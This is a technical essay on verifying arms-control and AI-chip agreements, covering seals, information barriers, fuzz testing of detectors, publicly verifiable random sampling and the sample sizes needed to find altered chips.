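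Nobody can watch a device for that long, so inspectors rely on seals. A seal has to show afterwards whether anyone opened the device, though it does not keep anyone out. It also needs a unique identity so that inspectors would notice a replacement. A tamper-indicating enclosure does the same for a whole casing. In the Los Alamos procedure, both sides put seals on the spare copies.

Geelhood and colleagues see minimal value in a state's own seals as protection against that state, because it could easily obtain identical replacements. They would have inspectors supply, apply and remove their own seals, then take them home to examine. They also wanted seals on the covers over the stored plutonium at Mayak, where inspectors were to draw containers at random. Without seals, the holder could move containers in and out between visits, and inspectors could learn little from a random sample about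 what had been there. Cameras alone would not be enough, because somebody could hang a poster of the normal scene in front of the lens. But no standard seal would fit, because the floor had to stay flat and free of wires. One suggestion was to put gravel or beads in the hole a crane uses to lift each cover and photograph the pattern, which any lift would disturb.

Britain and Norway field-tested seals in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, with a cobalt source in place of plutonium, and Britain played the inspectors. The inspectors dabbed glitter in glue onto the holder's seals, photographed the random pattern, and later flicked between old and new photographs to spot any change. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010) reports that the comparison worked very well. However, some seals peeled off the painted walls, vehicles proved almost impossible to seal,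 and applying and checking so many seals took a lot of time. The teams thought the method might work for short periods but that longer ones would need new ideas.

Small modules can shorten the period, because an inspector who personally carries a drawn module away hardly needs a seal. The British and Norwegian detector was modular for a related reason, so that the holder could replace any module at the inspector's request and the inspector could then examine the one removed. Even after a measurement, the inspector could check every module except the one that processed the data, so much less of the device was permanently off limits. But the Los Alamos warning that people lose track of very small modules applies even more to a loose chip, which anyone can hide in a hand and swap.

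### Security theatre

Much of this may be "security theater", according to Johnston and Warner in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. The term comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier and describes measures that look protective but hardly hinder a real adversary. Johnston and Warner looked for weaknesses in security devices at Argonne National Laboratory. After studying many hundreds of seals, they conclude that the programmes using them are largely security theater. Seals typically have serious design flaws, and the people who inspect them almost always lack the training to recognise tampering. In their experience, an adhesive label or a mechanical tamper switch is about as good as nothing.

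They are just as doubtful about information barriers. They expect that engineers can build a barrier that works and leaks nothing, but they suspect that nobody can make one that inspectors have reason to trust if the holder builds and operates it. Work on that problem has focused on software integrity, encryption and hidden switches, which they do not consider the most likely routes of attack.

Their case against seals rests on long experience of defeating them. Their case against information barriers is weaker because it relies on a checklist of 25 warning signs, including great pride in the technology, urgency to deploy it and a team of mostly engineers. By their own scoring, 68% of the signs apply to information barriers and 64% to seals, but only 24% to the rule that nobody may be alone with nuclear material. They admit that calling something theatre is a value judgement. Several of the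 signs describe a technology's promoters and provide little evidence about the device. A high score is a good reason to try to defeat a barrier before trusting it, but it doesn't show that any particular barrier would fail.

People who design seal programmes had already accepted part of the criticism. Geelhood and colleagues wrote that every known seal can be defeated, but that this becomes much harder if the inspectors make the seals and keep them before and after use, and if a second system with different weaknesses, such as video, covers the same object. The British and Norwegian teams also found layers of protection particularly important. Johnston and Warner are warier of layers. One of their warning signs is new technology added to old without fixing the old technology's main weakness. They accept that better seals are possible, and that even security theatre can be useful because it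 can get inspectors into a building, where they notice things informally. They want sceptical outsiders to attack a design early, while its makers can still change it.

The 2009 exercise supports their worry about false comfort. The teams grew friendlier during the week, and the inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts. Both sides finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. Ten years later, Kütt and Glaser judged that no information barrier had yet satisfied both a holder and an inspector. It seems safest to rely on a seal for hours or days at most, and to have an inspector accompany the drawn copy wherever possible.

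### Comparing a device with its earlier self

Vavrek and colleagues tested whether a device still behaved as it had before, whereas a seal records only whether somebody opened the casing. They adapted fuzz testing, in which programmers look for bugs by feeding a program random inputs. In their version, the inspector runs a device through a secret random series of settings, hands it to the holder for certification, and repeats the series after getting it back. If nobody has tampered with the device, the two sets of readings should differ only by chance.

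They tried this on a gamma-ray detector, a four-inch cube of sodium iodide connected to a small computer, with a weak caesium source beside it. Each series had 100 readings, 30 seconds long in the first test, with random values for settings such as the detector's gain. Every reading sorted the gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. To compare a reading with its repeat, they calculated

χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (*p*ⱼ − *p*′ⱼ)² / (*p*ⱼ + *p*′ⱼ)

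where *p*ⱼ and *p*′ⱼ are the counts in channel *j* the first and second time. The denominator is about the squared difference that chance alone would produce, so a result near 1 means noise, and a much larger one means that something has changed.

Vavrek and colleagues then tampered with the device in two ways, each time hiding code in a widely used software library. The library was outside the measuring program, so a hash of that program would not have changed. The first version duplicated 10% of the counts, but only between two and three in the afternoon, the agreed time for measuring a warhead in the test scenario. A holder could then remove a tenth of the gamma-emitting material and still show the expected count. But the inspector also set the computer's clock at random, to times between one and four o'clock. About a third of the readings fell in the hour when the code was active, and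 38 of the 100 comparisons exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none for the clean device.

The second piece of code added or dropped counts to bring the total closer to an expected figure, which would conceal missing material at any time of day. The random detector settings changed the total, so the code adjusted it, and 70 of 100 comparisons exceeded the threshold. The threshold was 4 this time because even the clean device had drifted more between the two series. One of the clean device's readings still set off a false alarm. Vavrek and colleagues admit that they set these thresholds somewhat ad hoc. They also ran each pair of series in one place within a few hours, whereas a real detector might travel abroad and come back weeks later to a room at a different temperature.

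Testing with caesium would have missed more sophisticated tampering, such as code that acts only in the presence of plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, and tests with those materials are much harder to arrange. A holder could also restore the original software before returning the device, so the device has to be handed over immediately after the measurement. Detecting code that deletes itself after the measurement requires another series of tests beforehand, if the treaty permits one. A device behind an information barrier may output only one to six bits, which leaves the inspector little to compare.

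The experiment compared two series of readings from the same detector, so it can reveal only what changed after the first series. A flaw in the shared design would affect both series equally. Checking whether two copies are equivalent means comparing detectors whose crystals and electronics already differ slightly. The project's web page, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering*, lists a January 2026 preprint on such comparisons by Li, Vavrek and Peisert. If the parties have already made several copies for a random draw, Vavrek and colleagues suggest running a different series on each to cover more settings in the same time.

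## Drawing a sample that outsiders can check

Seals and retests protect an item once it has been drawn, but they cannot correct a rigged draw. Inspections may hold a draw to three standards: the holder cannot predict it, neither party can influence it, and outsiders who were not present can verify it afterwards. An inspector who picks serial numbers in private meets only the first. Nobody else can tell whether the numbers came from a random number generator, a hunch or a tip-off.

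Between two rival states, it may be enough for the inspecting state to choose a copy privately. It wants to find altered copies, so it has no motive to avoid them, and neither state has to convince anyone else. Once the holder has certified every copy, it doesn't mind which one the inspector takes.

The holder starts to care how the sample is drawn when a bad finding could hurt it. NIST's *Unpredictable Sampling*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a shipment of fruit arriving at a foreign port. Officials test one crate, find a dangerous pest and stop the unloading. The fruit rots and other countries impose an embargo, but later tests find no other infected crate. The officials then admit that an anonymous caller told them which crate to test. NIST adds that similar cases have happened. An infected crate found by random sampling suggests that there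 are more, but one found through a tip shows only that that crate is infected. Similarly, a rival could bribe a technician to alter a single chip, then pick that chip and claim it was drawn at random. Inspectors may have good reason to follow up a tip, but they shouldn't report the result as a random finding.

A private choice is weakest when the holder pays the auditor. The auditor can tell its client the choice in advance, or choose from racks it knows to be clean. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, point out that an auditor with inside help can bias a sample toward too many faulty items as well as too few. Even an honest auditor cannot show that it was honest. One aim of public randomness, according to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, is to stop auditors from biasing selections "or being accused of it".

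### The order of events

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, faced a similar problem in choosing people. Every year it picks ten volunteers at random, from about a hundred, for the committee that nominates its leaders. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, also known as RFC 3797, set out a way to do this that anyone could check. The same steps work for chips:

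1. The holder publishes a numbered list of the stock.
2. The parties publish the rule: how many items to draw, which future random value to use, and the exact calculation that turns this value into a sample.
3. Everyone waits for the random value, which does not exist yet.
4. The inspector announces the value and the sample, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Suppose a company publishes a list of 1,000 serial numbers and agrees to a sample of 100. The rule names two lotteries and a day of horse races, all in the following week. Eastlake's own example has made-up results for such events: a lottery number of 9319, winning horses 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12, and six numbers from another lottery. Written in the agreed format, they form one string:

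9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

The rule attaches a counter, starting at zero, to both ends of the string and hashes the result. A hash is also a very large number, and dividing this one by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 241. Places on the list start at 1, so the inspector adds one and takes the chip at place 242. For the next pick the counter goes up by one, which gives a new hash, and the inspector divides by 999 because 999 chips remain. The remainder is 927, so the pick is the 928th remaining chip, which stood at place 929 on the original list. The third pick is at place 111. After 100 rounds the sample is complete, and a reader in another country who has the list and the lottery results will get the same 100 places. (Eastlake used MD5, a hash method that cryptographers have since broken for other purposes. A new procedure would use SHA-256.)

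The list has to stay fixed once it is public. If the company added a single serial number, the inspector would divide the first hash by 1,001, and the same lottery results would put the first pick at place 87 instead of 242. A holder that could still edit the list after the lottery could keep adding or removing entries until its altered chips fell outside the sample. Eastlake opposed changes even before the lottery, because "such dinking with the list after its publication just smells bad". He would leave people of doubtful eligibility on the list and, if one came up, skip to the next pick. Skipping is harmless with volunteers, but a chip audit should count any drawn chip that the holder cannot produce as a failure. Otherwise, the holder could declare an altered chip lost as soon as the inspector drew it.

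Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, warn that when a single auditor records when it received a list, outsiders must trust that auditor not to collude. The holder could wait for the random value, arrange its list to suit that value, and have the auditor certify that the list arrived the day before. Publishing the list where many people will see it prevents this. If the list is secret, the holder can publish a commitment to it and show the serial numbers only to the inspector.

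Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages donations, follows this order in its lottery, in which donors pay into a common pot. For the January 2025 draw, it stopped taking entries on 8 January and accepted no payments confirmed after 22 January. It used a random value that NIST was due to publish at noon on 29 January.

The random value must also have enough possible outcomes. If the rule depended on one throw of an ordinary die, it could produce only six different samples of 100 chips. The holder could calculate all six in advance and keep its altered chips among the serial numbers that none of them included, which would be at least 400 of the 1,000. Eastlake measures the number of possible outcomes in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number. A draw of ten people from a hundred needs 44 bits for every set of ten to be possible, but he considers 40 bits enough in practice, even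 for large pools, because the remaining unevenness is insignificant.

In a public draw, unlike a private one, the holder learns which chips it must hand over at the same moment as everyone else, so inspectors need to seal the stock, or stand next to it, before the random value appears. Alternatively, the inspector could commit beforehand to a secret random string, which the selection rule would combine with the public value. The inspector would then know the sample but could not change it, and would reveal the string on arrival. A corrupt auditor could still leak the string, so this method suits rivals better than an auditor and its client.

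### Dice

Onlookers can watch a die fall, which makes dice easier to check than a program choosing numbers on an official's laptop. In 2006, Cordero studied dice for election audits with David Wagner and David Dill, and found that each way of making a public selection had its own pitfalls, some of them far from obvious. Public perception was also an obstacle. Some election officials feared that dice would look like gambling, though others embraced them, and simpler methods were sometimes chosen over technically better ones.

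Ten-sided dice suit a list of 1,000. Three dice of different colours, read in a fixed order, give a number from 000 to 999, with 000 standing for place 1,000. Drawing 100 different chips takes about 105 throws, because a few numbers will repeat. The parties have to agree beforehand on the order of the colours and on what to do when a die lands tilted against a wall, because an official who can decide whether a throw counts after seeing it can steer the draw.

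Several American states and counties avoid the hundred throws by using dice only to make a seed, a starting number from which a public program calculates a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same sequence. These states and counties use the method in risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported election result. According to Votebeat (2022), employees of Pennsylvania's Department of State rolled 20 ten-sided dice on a live webcast that November. In Orange County, California, members of the public help roll the dice. OC Vote's *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the 20-digit result and names the program, so observers with the ballot manifest, a list of the stored ballots, can reproduce the sample.

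Dice can be loaded, and a skilled person can place a die instead of throwing it. Georgia reduces the risk by dividing the rolls among many people. Georgia Recorder reports that 20 participants each rolled one die in a public session. One cheat there could fix only one of the seed's 20 digits, but 19 cheats working together could narrow the seed to ten possibilities. *Boulder County 2008 General Election Audit* describes a Colorado procedure intended to satisfy even observers who trust only one of the people throwing. One way to achieve this is to have everyone throw a full set of dice, add the digits in each position across all the sets, and keep only the last digit of each sum. One honest set then makes every digit random, provided that nobody can arrange their own dice after seeing the honest ones.

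A live webcast lets people who can't attend watch, but only if the officials announce it in advance. A recording is much weaker evidence, because somebody could film ten sessions and publish the one they liked.

### Coin flips at a distance

Two parties that do not trust each other to pick at random can each contribute a number. Suppose the holder picks 617 and the inspector picks 508. They add the numbers to get 1,125, keep the last three digits, and draw the chip at place 125. The result is random if at least one of them picks at random and the other chooses without knowing that number. If the inspector revealed its number first, the holder could choose one that selects whichever chip it wants, so both publish commitments to their numbers before either reveals one.

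*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that uses this technique to monitor an AI data centre's traffic. Certain fields in network messages can hold arbitrary values, which either side could use to smuggle information, so the device overwrites them with random ones. The holder and the inspector each supply a number generator. Both generators commit to their values, then reveal them, and the device combines the values bit by bit with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. XOR serves the same purpose here as adding and keeping the last digits.

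Commitments stop the parties from changing their numbers, but they do not force anyone to reveal one. The last party to reveal already knows the outcome and can claim that its computer crashed if the outcome is bad. If the parties then start again, that party gets a second draw. To prevent this, the inspector should reveal first, and the holder's silence should count as a failed inspection. The inspector then has to reveal its number before it knows the result, so it cannot back out of a result it dislikes. The holder knows the result first, but gains nothing by refusing to continue.

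A coin flip between a holder and its paid auditor can't prove to outsiders that the draw was random, because the two could agree on both numbers in advance and then publish a valid exchange of commitments. For outsiders to trust the draw, at least part of the randomness has to come from a source neither party controls.

### Lotteries

Lottery operators have no stake in the inspection, and they hold draws on a fixed schedule under close scrutiny. Eastlake notes that anyone who did rig a lottery would almost certainly do it to win the money. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) also mentions lottery results as a source of shared randomness for choosing test data. The case for lotteries is weaker when the holder is a government that runs the lottery, so rival states would do better to use a third country's.

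Most of the trouble the IETF had with public numbers came from stock prices and trading volumes. Exchanges suspend trading, companies merge or split their shares, and a volume once published in thousands may appear in hundreds. Somebody then has to interpret the rule after the numbers are known, which is the discretion the rule was supposed to remove. Eastlake recommends using three or four sources, since each additional one may be late or cancelled, and putting a strong one last. If the lotteries come first and a horse race last, a person who can influence the race can calculate which winner would give the sample they want.

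### Beacons

With a randomness beacon, the parties don't have to agree on which lotteries to use for random numbers. NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value has a number, a time and a digital signature, which only NIST can produce but anyone can check. It also contains the hash of the previous value, so if NIST replaced an old value, the hash in the next one would no longer match.

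Karamuk and colleagues describe NIST's rule for using a beacon in an audit. The auditor first publishes a statement *S*, which could contain the list, the sample size and the exact minute whose value will count. When the beacon value *R* appears, the seed is

Hash(*S* ‖ *R*)

where ‖ means that one follows directly after the other. Hashing in the statement ties the draw to this particular audit. Two audits that use the same minute get unrelated samples, and anyone who later alters a serial number in *S* will get a seed that no longer produces the published sample.

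One organisation runs this beacon, so a dishonest operator could calculate values in advance and sell them, and the published record would show nothing wrong. Kelsey and colleagues' design limits this by mixing in outside values at scheduled times, because nobody can calculate the beacon's later values until the outside value exists. Outsiders still have to take some things on trust, such as whether the beacon really combines several random number generators.

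The design also lets users combine beacons run by different organisations or countries. Each value a beacon publishes commits it to a random number that it reveals in its next value, so every beacon must choose its number before seeing the others. The combination is then random if at least one beacon is honest. This could suit the United States and China better than a beacon run by an American agency. A dishonest beacon could still fail to publish its next value, so the parties also need a rule for that.

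A beacon can also stop working for reasons unrelated to cheating. In January 2019, the organisers of an earlier donor lottery found that a US government shutdown had taken the NIST beacon offline. *Announcing an updated drawing protocol* describes their switch to a public list of earthquakes. But the final digits of an earthquake's reported latitude are hard for outsiders to check, and seismologists have no reason to protect them from tampering by someone with money at stake. The organisers went back to the NIST beacon when it was running again.

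The drand network divides the job of generating random values among many independent operators. It publishes a value every three seconds, derived from a signature that requires a minimum number of operators, called the threshold. Any group that meets the threshold produces the same signature, so no operator gains by submitting its share last or withholding it. A group below the threshold can neither predict the value nor change it. If enough operators conspired to meet the threshold, they could calculate future values in secret, and a holder who bought those values could arrange its list to get a favorable sample. Karamuk and colleagues explicitly assume that no such conspiracy exists, because their protocol cannot check for one.

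Ethereum, a large blockchain, also produces a public random value, called RANDAO, but Karamuk and colleagues reject it. Ethereum's participants take turns adding blocks of transactions, and each block contributes to the value. A participant with one of the last turns in a cycle can calculate the result with and without its own contribution. If it prefers the result without, it can skip its turn, losing the payment for that block. The last participant can therefore choose between two values, and somebody who controls the last three turns can choose among up to eight. Somebody trying to win a small lottery prize may not find this worth the lost payments, but a holder hiding altered chips may.

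### Drawing until the sample looks clean

Even with a perfect beacon, a holder can cheat by making several draws and showing only the best, which blockchain engineers call grinding. It can register five versions of the same list, each in a different order, before the beacon value appears. The value then gives five different samples, and the holder publishes the version whose sample contains no altered items. Outsiders who check that version will find that the list was registered first, the value is genuine and the calculation is right.

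If one draw catches the holder with probability *P*, all of *g* independent draws catch it with probability *P*^*g*. The holder needs only one clean sample, so it escapes with probability

1 − *P*^*g*

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 items are altered and the sample is 100. One honest draw includes at least one altered item about 65% of the time, so the holder escapes detection with probability 0.35. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that this rises to 0.88 if the holder secretly makes five draws and chooses which one to use. The attack is harder when more items are altered, but trying again takes almost no effort when the stock is a list on a computer. Their program took a fifth of a second on a laptop to commit to a list of 100,000 items.

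| Hidden draws | Holder escapes with 10 altered items | Holder escapes with 50 altered items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.45% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.2% |
| 100 | almost certain | 36% |
| 1,440 | almost certain | 99.8% |

The last row gives the number of values the NIST beacon publishes in a day. An auditor who says they used the beacon but didn't announce beforehand which minute would count could have tried all of that day's values.

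Hidden draws also greatly weaken deterrence. If a holder has altered a single item and the sample is a tenth of the stock, one draw has a 10% chance of including that item. A holder that weighs gains against penalties will stay honest if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. Karamuk and colleagues find that with five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

An inspector can use the same trick against the holder. To get one particular chip into a 10% sample, the inspector could draw five samples and publish one that includes the chip, which raises the chance from 10% to 41%.

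The defence is to let only one draw count. The parties name the audit in advance and announce where the list will appear, and outsiders reject a second list for the same audit. In NoCherry, the protocol of Karamuk and colleagues, several independent servers enforce such a rule. The parties must also treat an abandoned draw as a failed audit. Otherwise the holder can register one list at a time, blame a technical fault whenever the sample looks bad, and start again under a new audit name. This means a genuine fault will sometimes cause an honest holder to fail.

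### What witnesses cannot see

A witness who has checked every step knows that the 100 serial numbers are a random sample of the published list, but not that the list includes every chip. A company with 1,050 chips could leave the 50 altered ones off its list, and no draw from the remaining 1,000 would find them. Karamuk and colleagues make the same point about their protocol and note that election audits address this problem through a separate compliance audit. For chips, inspectors would need other evidence, such as delivery records, a count of the racks or the data centre's power use.

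Distant witnesses also cannot tell whether a serial number belongs to the chip on the table. When the draw selects the chip at place 242, a technician fetches a chip with the matching serial number printed on it. A holder with ten altered chips needs only ten unaltered spares with duplicate numbers to hand over whenever an altered chip is drawn. The laboratory would then find nothing, even though the draw was conducted properly.

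Inspectors can make it harder to swap the selected chips by sealing all the chips before the random value appears, and by having the people who watched the draw also watch the chips being removed. They can also draw positions instead of serial numbers, for example the third chip in the fifth server of rack 12. Duplicating a rack is harder than duplicating a label, although the holder could still move chips between positions before they are sealed.

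The owner of a test set can publish a cryptographic commitment to each question's full text, so outsiders can later check that a sampled question matches its entry on the list. Nobody can hash a chip, so matching a chip to its entry depends on seals and on people who saw the inspector take it.

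## How large the sample must be

Even a draw that satisfies every witness can be too small to find an altered chip. If 1,000 chips in a stock of 100,000 are altered, an inspector who opens 20 will miss all of them about four times out of five. The right sample size depends on how many items the stock holds, how many are altered, and what chance of missing them all the inspector will accept. The examples below use a stock of 100,000 chips and accept a 5% chance of a miss, or 95% detection. They also assume at first that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens.

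### Counting the clean samples

If two of the ten balls in the earlier bag stand for altered chips, 56 of the 120 possible samples of three contain neither. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Larger stocks work the same way. Write C(*N*, *m*) for the number of different samples of *m* items that a stock of *N* allows. If *k* items are altered, C(*N* − *k*, *m*) of those samples are clean, and the chance that the sample includes at least one altered item is

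*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

This is exact, but it is awkward to turn around when the inspector wants to know *m*. For a small sample from a large stock there is a shortcut. Taking out one chip hardly changes the mix of those that remain, so every draw has about the same chance, *k*/*N*, of hitting an altered one, and

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

American meat inspectors use this version. The Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) tabulates how many samples it takes to find at least one violation at a given violation rate. With 1% of the stock altered, the chance that *m* draws all miss the altered items, 0.99^*m*, first falls below 0.05 at 299 draws.

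The shortcut goes wrong when the sample is a large part of the stock. It then helps to follow the altered chips instead of the draws. Each one escapes a sample of *m* with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, and the inspector misses only if all *k* escape, which happens with probability of about (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. (Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reason this way when they find that testing one finished device in 1,000 would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised ones 63% of the time.) To be more exact, once the first altered chip has escaped, the second must escape a sample from the other *N* − 1 items, the third a sample from *N* − 2, and so on. Using the average of these stock sizes for all of them, and writing *b* for the acceptable chance of a miss, gives

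*m* ≈ (*N* − (*k* − 1)/2) × (1 − *b*^(1/*k*))

The International Atomic Energy Agency needs the same sum when it checks whether a state has diverted nuclear material from its declared stores. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) gives the basic formula as

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up

Here *n* is the sample size, *β* is the chance of a miss and *D* is the number of defective items. This formula omits the subtraction in the previous one, so it gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case relevant to safeguards.

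| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Sample for 95% detection | By the IAEA formula | By the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 298 | 300 | 299 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 2,952 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 25,886 | 25,887 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95,000 | 299,572 |

In the last row the shortcut asks for three times as many chips as exist.

### The smallest number worth finding

When the number of altered chips falls tenfold, the required sample grows nearly tenfold, until it approaches the whole stock. The size of the stock matters far less if the altered share stays the same. With 1% of chips altered, a 95% chance of drawing at least one altered chip requires 258 draws from a stock of 1,000, 294 from 10,000, 298 from 100,000 and 299 from a million.

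But a cheat has no reason to alter a fixed share of the chips. If ten altered chips are enough for its purpose, the inspector has to open about 26% of the stock, whether the stock is 1,000 chips or a million, so the inspector must open twice as many chips if the company doubles the size of its data centre.

The inspector therefore has to work back from the harm to the number of items. The IAEA does this by dividing the amount of material a state would need to divert by the amount in each item. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an enrichment plant with 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", here 75 kg, so a diverter has to take uranium from at least two cylinders, and *D* is 2.

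For chips, the sample size depends on how much hidden computing would matter. If a secret project needs the computing power of 1,000 chips and each alteration hides all of a chip's work, the holder must alter 1,000 chips, and 298 draws are enough. If each alteration hides only a tenth of a chip's work, the holder must alter 10,000, so 29 draws are enough, provided the laboratory can detect the subtler change.

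*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same reasoning, without figures, when it suggests that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough. Training a frontier model takes many chips, so a diversion on that scale is hard to miss. The argument doesn't cover every kind of cheating, because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, someone smuggling a powerful model out of a protected system may need to compromise only one device. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip, the inspector would have to open 95,000 of the 100,000, and would do better to spend the money on guarding the model.

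### Missed chips and false alarms

A laboratory will sometimes open an altered chip and miss the alteration. If it recognises an altered chip with probability *q*, each draw exposes one with probability *qk*/*N* instead of *k*/*N*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, a laboratory that recognises half of them needs about 600 draws, twice as many as if it recognised them all. If only ten chips are altered, it needs about 51,800. If fewer than five are altered, no sample is large enough. Even if the laboratory opened all 100,000 chips, it would miss all four altered ones one time in 16, which is more than 5%.

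These figures are valid only if each examination succeeds or fails independently of the others. That may be true if the misses come from tired technicians or blurred scans. But if the laboratory can't recognise a certain kind of alteration at all, the holder will use that kind, and doubling the sample won't help detect it.

Nuclear inspectors expect a state that diverts material to plan around what their instruments can detect. A state that wants 75 kg can take more than half the contents of two cylinders or a little from each of a hundred. Under IAEA procedure, a cylinder counts as defective only if it measures more than three standard deviations below its declared content. The least precise method in Bevill and colleagues' example has a standard deviation of 15%, so it flags only a cylinder that appears to be missing more than 45%. The most precise method flags a shortfall of 0.3%, but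 the inspectors use it on only seven cylinders. Taking a little from many cylinders makes each loss harder to detect but gives the inspectors more chances to detect one. Bevill and colleagues therefore calculate the detection probability for many possible numbers of defective cylinders and report the lowest. *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, a study of the IAEA's methods, adds a test on the combined difference between declared and measured values, which detects small falsifications better than checking each item alone.

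The threshold is as high as three standard deviations because clean items vary too. With normally distributed errors, about one clean item in 740 will fall below it by chance. An inspector who measures 300 clean items will have at least one false alarm about a third of the time. A chip laboratory that wrongly flagged 1% of clean chips would have at least one false alarm in 95% of audits of a clean stock. To keep that share below 5% with 298 draws, it could wrongly flag only about one clean chip in 5,800.

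The IAEA treats an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems right for chips as well. The first test must then leave enough of the chip intact for a second one. The alternative is to ignore a single alarm and act only on two. With 1,000 altered chips in the stock, 298 draws have only an 80% chance of including at least two of them, and getting back to 95% takes about 470 draws.

### What 300 clean chips prove

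If all 300 chips in a sample are clean, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are altered. If 1,000 or more were altered, a sample of 300 would be entirely clean less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of clean draws gives the approximate upper limit on the altered share, which here is 3/300, or 1%.

An inspector who finds no altered chips in a sample cannot conclude that there are none. The North American Plant Protection Organization tells its inspectors that sampling can never prove a pest absent, only show, with a known confidence, that it is rarer than some level. A sample of 300 chips, for example, will nearly always miss ten altered ones, so a clean result is almost no evidence that they are absent.

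The chance that the holder is honest also depends on what the inspector had reason to believe beforehand, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance of honesty. If a holder has altered either 1,000 chips or none, an inspector who thought both equally likely should put the chance of cheating at about 5% after 300 clean draws. An inspector who was 90% sure of cheating should still put it at about 30%.

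### Clusters and repeat visits

Sampling whole racks is easier than sampling single chips from all over a data centre, but it is likely to miss altered chips concentrated in a few racks. If the stock fills 1,000 racks of 100 chips and the holder has put 1,000 altered chips in ten racks, an inspector who opens every chip in three randomly chosen racks has only a 3% chance of finding an altered one. Drawing 300 chips individually at random from the whole stock gives a 95% chance, however the holder has arranged them.

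A stratified draw, like the earlier draw of one device from each batch, is safer still. Drawing three chips from each of 100 rooms is certain to expose a room in which every chip is altered, and it still gives a 95% chance of detection if the holder spreads the altered chips evenly.

Inspectors who plan for each stratum separately can also miss thefts that draw on several strata. In Bevill and colleagues' example, a diverter who takes only enriched uranium needs two cylinders, although the first supplies 60 of the 75 kg. The diverter does better to empty one enriched cylinder and make up the rest with about four tonnes of depleted uranium from another stratum. The inspectors' 44 measurements would catch the theft of enriched uranium 8.8% of the time, and their measurements of the depleted uranium would catch the other theft 2.6% of the time, which gives an 11.2% chance of catching at least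 one. The example simplifies how a state would enrich the material, and its numbers are invented, though Bevill and colleagues call them representative of real calculations. A chip inspector faces the same problem where a data centre holds several models of chip, since a holder can combine a few of the fastest with a larger number of older ones.

Repeat visits raise the chance of detection if the inspector draws a new random sample each time and the altered chips stay where they are. One sample of 300 chips has a 3% chance of including at least one of ten altered chips. Twelve monthly samples have about a 30% chance, and it takes 100 months to reach 95%.

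This calculation holds only if each check is an independent chance of detection. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of AI training in a facility's electricity use and divides each day into 288 five-minute windows. If a method caught a hidden training run in just 1% of windows, and the windows were independent, it would catch the run on 94% of days. But the paper's simulated runs keep the same rhythm and background load all day, so a disguise that works at nine in the morning will probably still work at noon. Similarly, a laboratory with a blind spot will have it on every visit.

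### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The samples described so far had a fixed size. In a risk-limiting election audit, auditors instead keep drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough to confirm the result or they have counted every ballot. They set a limit beforehand on the "risk", which is the chance of confirming a wrong result.

When the official count in a two-candidate race gives the winner 60% and the risk limit is 5%, one common method requires about 150 ballots on average if the count is right. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.2, which is 60% divided by 50%, for every ballot for the reported winner, and by 0.8 for every ballot for the loser. They stop once the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

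If the race was really a tie, each sampled ballot is equally likely to be for either candidate, and the multipliers average 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and whose chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. That limit holds however often the auditors check the score. If the score never reaches 20, they count every ballot, and the full count replaces the reported result.

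An inspector can keep score in the same way with chips. To rule out that 1% or more of the stock is altered, the inspector multiplies the score by 1/0.99 for each clean chip, and the score passes 20 at the 299th. A clean stock therefore takes as much work as before, but the inspector can stop early on finding an altered chip. If 1,000 chips are altered, an inspector who opens chips one at a time will find the first altered one after opening about 100 on average.

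Keeping score helps more when some innocent faults are likely. If 0.1% of chips leave the factory with a harmless defect that looks like tampering, and the inspector wants to rule out a rate of 1%, each clean chip raises the score by about 0.9% and each faulty one cuts it to a tenth. With no faulty chips, the score reaches 20 after about 330 clean ones. One harmless defect no longer fails the holder, but each faulty chip adds about 250 to the number of clean chips needed.

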